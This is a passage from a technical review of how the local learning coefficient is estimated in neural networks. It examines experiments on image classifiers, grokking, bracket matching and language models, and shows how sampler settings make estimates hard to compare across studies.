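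Refined coefficients do not add up to the coefficient of the whole network. For the loss ½(xy − 1)² at (1, 1), each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is fixed, and the two together also have a coefficient of 1/2. Data-refined estimates have another problem because a network trained on mixed text is generally not at a minimum of the loss on code alone.

### Image classifiers

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, using five networks at each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the local learning coefficient and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. Stronger penalties on large weights also led to lower estimates.

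Within each set of experiments, every network had the same sampler settings. Removing the negative estimates and divergent chains by hand reportedly only widened the error bars. But if some learning rates caused more failures than others, removing the failures could bias the comparison.

The chains were too short for the cutoff of about 0.0002 to matter. After 3,000 steps, a direction contributes much less than 1/2 unless its curvature is well above 0.36. The estimates therefore depend on curvature as well as degeneracy. Halving every curvature would leave λ unchanged, but it would lower the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.36 from 0.32 to 0.20. Gradient descent is unstable in directions whose curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, so a high learning rate rules out strongly curved minima. Weaker curvature could explain some of the lower estimates without any change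 in λ.

A second experiment compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find regions with low local free energy. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits 80 times with each optimizer. The estimates were all on the order of 1,000, varied little between runs, and were lower for entropy-SGD, as predicted. This supports the estimate as a measure of finite-scale geometry, since entropy-SGD works on the local free energy with the same kind of Gaussian pull as the estimator.

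### Grokking and bracket matching

The networks in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* learned addition modulo a prime p. In 100 runs with p = 53, the average estimate of the local learning coefficient rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen sums increased sharply. Accuracy on the training data barely changed during this period. The Hessian trace followed a similar path until the networks generalized, then rose while the estimate continued to fall.

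The paper keeps the sampler settings fixed, at nβ = 30 and γ = 5, and interprets the values only "up to an estimator-dependent scale". It also derives a formula for a typical solution with K hidden units,

λ = ½K(3p − 1),

and reports that the final estimates grow linearly with both K and p, as predicted. This is a weak test of the formula, because the networks have 3pK parameters. Half the parameter count grows in almost the same way.

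The estimates could hardly match the formula's values. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896. The training set contains 40 percent of the 2,809 possible sums, with 53 outputs for each. Once the network fits these outputs, its training loss can have nonzero curvature in at most about 59,600 directions. In the quadratic approximation, these directions contribute at most 29,800 to the estimate, even without a cutoff.

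Wang and Murfet also changed the training data of their bracket-matching networks. They first estimated the coefficients of 15 existing networks on the original data and on two altered datasets. One altered dataset had extra sequences that were correctly nested except for two closing brackets at the end. It was meant to raise the coefficient of networks that check the nesting, and the estimates rose for these networks but hardly changed for those that only count brackets. The other was meant to raise the coefficient of the counting networks, but the estimates fell for all networks, and most for those that check the nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for their linear approximation.

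They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset. All 100 trained on the first altered dataset learned to count. On the second, more learned to check the nesting than on the original data. In both cases, training shifted toward the solution whose estimate had fallen relative to the other's. This is stronger evidence than two curves changing at the same time, although the new data may also have affected training in other ways.

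The sampler needed careful calibration. Larger steps tended to make it unstable, so the experiments used 5,000 very small ones. The networks were also chosen partly because sampling was stable on them, so the results may not hold for networks that are harder to sample.

### Comparing published settings

A quadratic minimum with 1,000 directions of curvature 0.1 and no other curved directions has a coefficient of 500. To show how much the settings matter, the last column of the table gives the estimate that each experiment's settings would produce for this minimum at the end of a chain, according to the earlier formulas for the pull and the chain length.

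| Experiment | nβ | γ | Cutoff γ/(nβ) | Estimate when λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest linear networks | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 | 500 |
| ResNet18 | 4,600 | 1 | 0.0002 | 120 |
| Grokking | 30 | 5 | 0.17 | 80 |
| Regression transformer | 67 | 67 | 1 | 45 |
| Language model | 22 | 100 or 200 | 4.6 or 9.2 | 11 or 5 |
| Bracket matching | 100 | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| Single attention heads | 30 | 200 | 6.7 | 7 |

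The same minimum would give readings ranging from 500 down to 7 or less. In the first three rows, the chains end before the pull has much effect, so the estimate leaves out more than the cutoff from the pull implies. Real networks also differ in the units of their loss and the typical size of their weights, both of which change the curvatures. A higher reading for an image classifier than for a language model therefore does not show that the classifier has a higher coefficient.

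Comparisons within one experiment are safer because the sampler settings are the same for every network or checkpoint. In these comparisons, the estimates change in repeatable ways, often at the same time as the network's behavior. This is good evidence that they measure a real property of the loss landscape at that scale, but not that any estimate equals λ(w*).

The estimate can be far below the true coefficient, λ. Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient at the end of training for ten language models of the same design as Hoogland and colleagues' model. The values were stable across runs and were a tiny fraction of the 3.4 million parameters. However, an estimate can be low even at a regular minimum. If every direction had a curvature of 0.001, the minimum would be regular and λ would be 1.7 million, but at nβ = 22 and γ = 100 the estimate would be only about 360.
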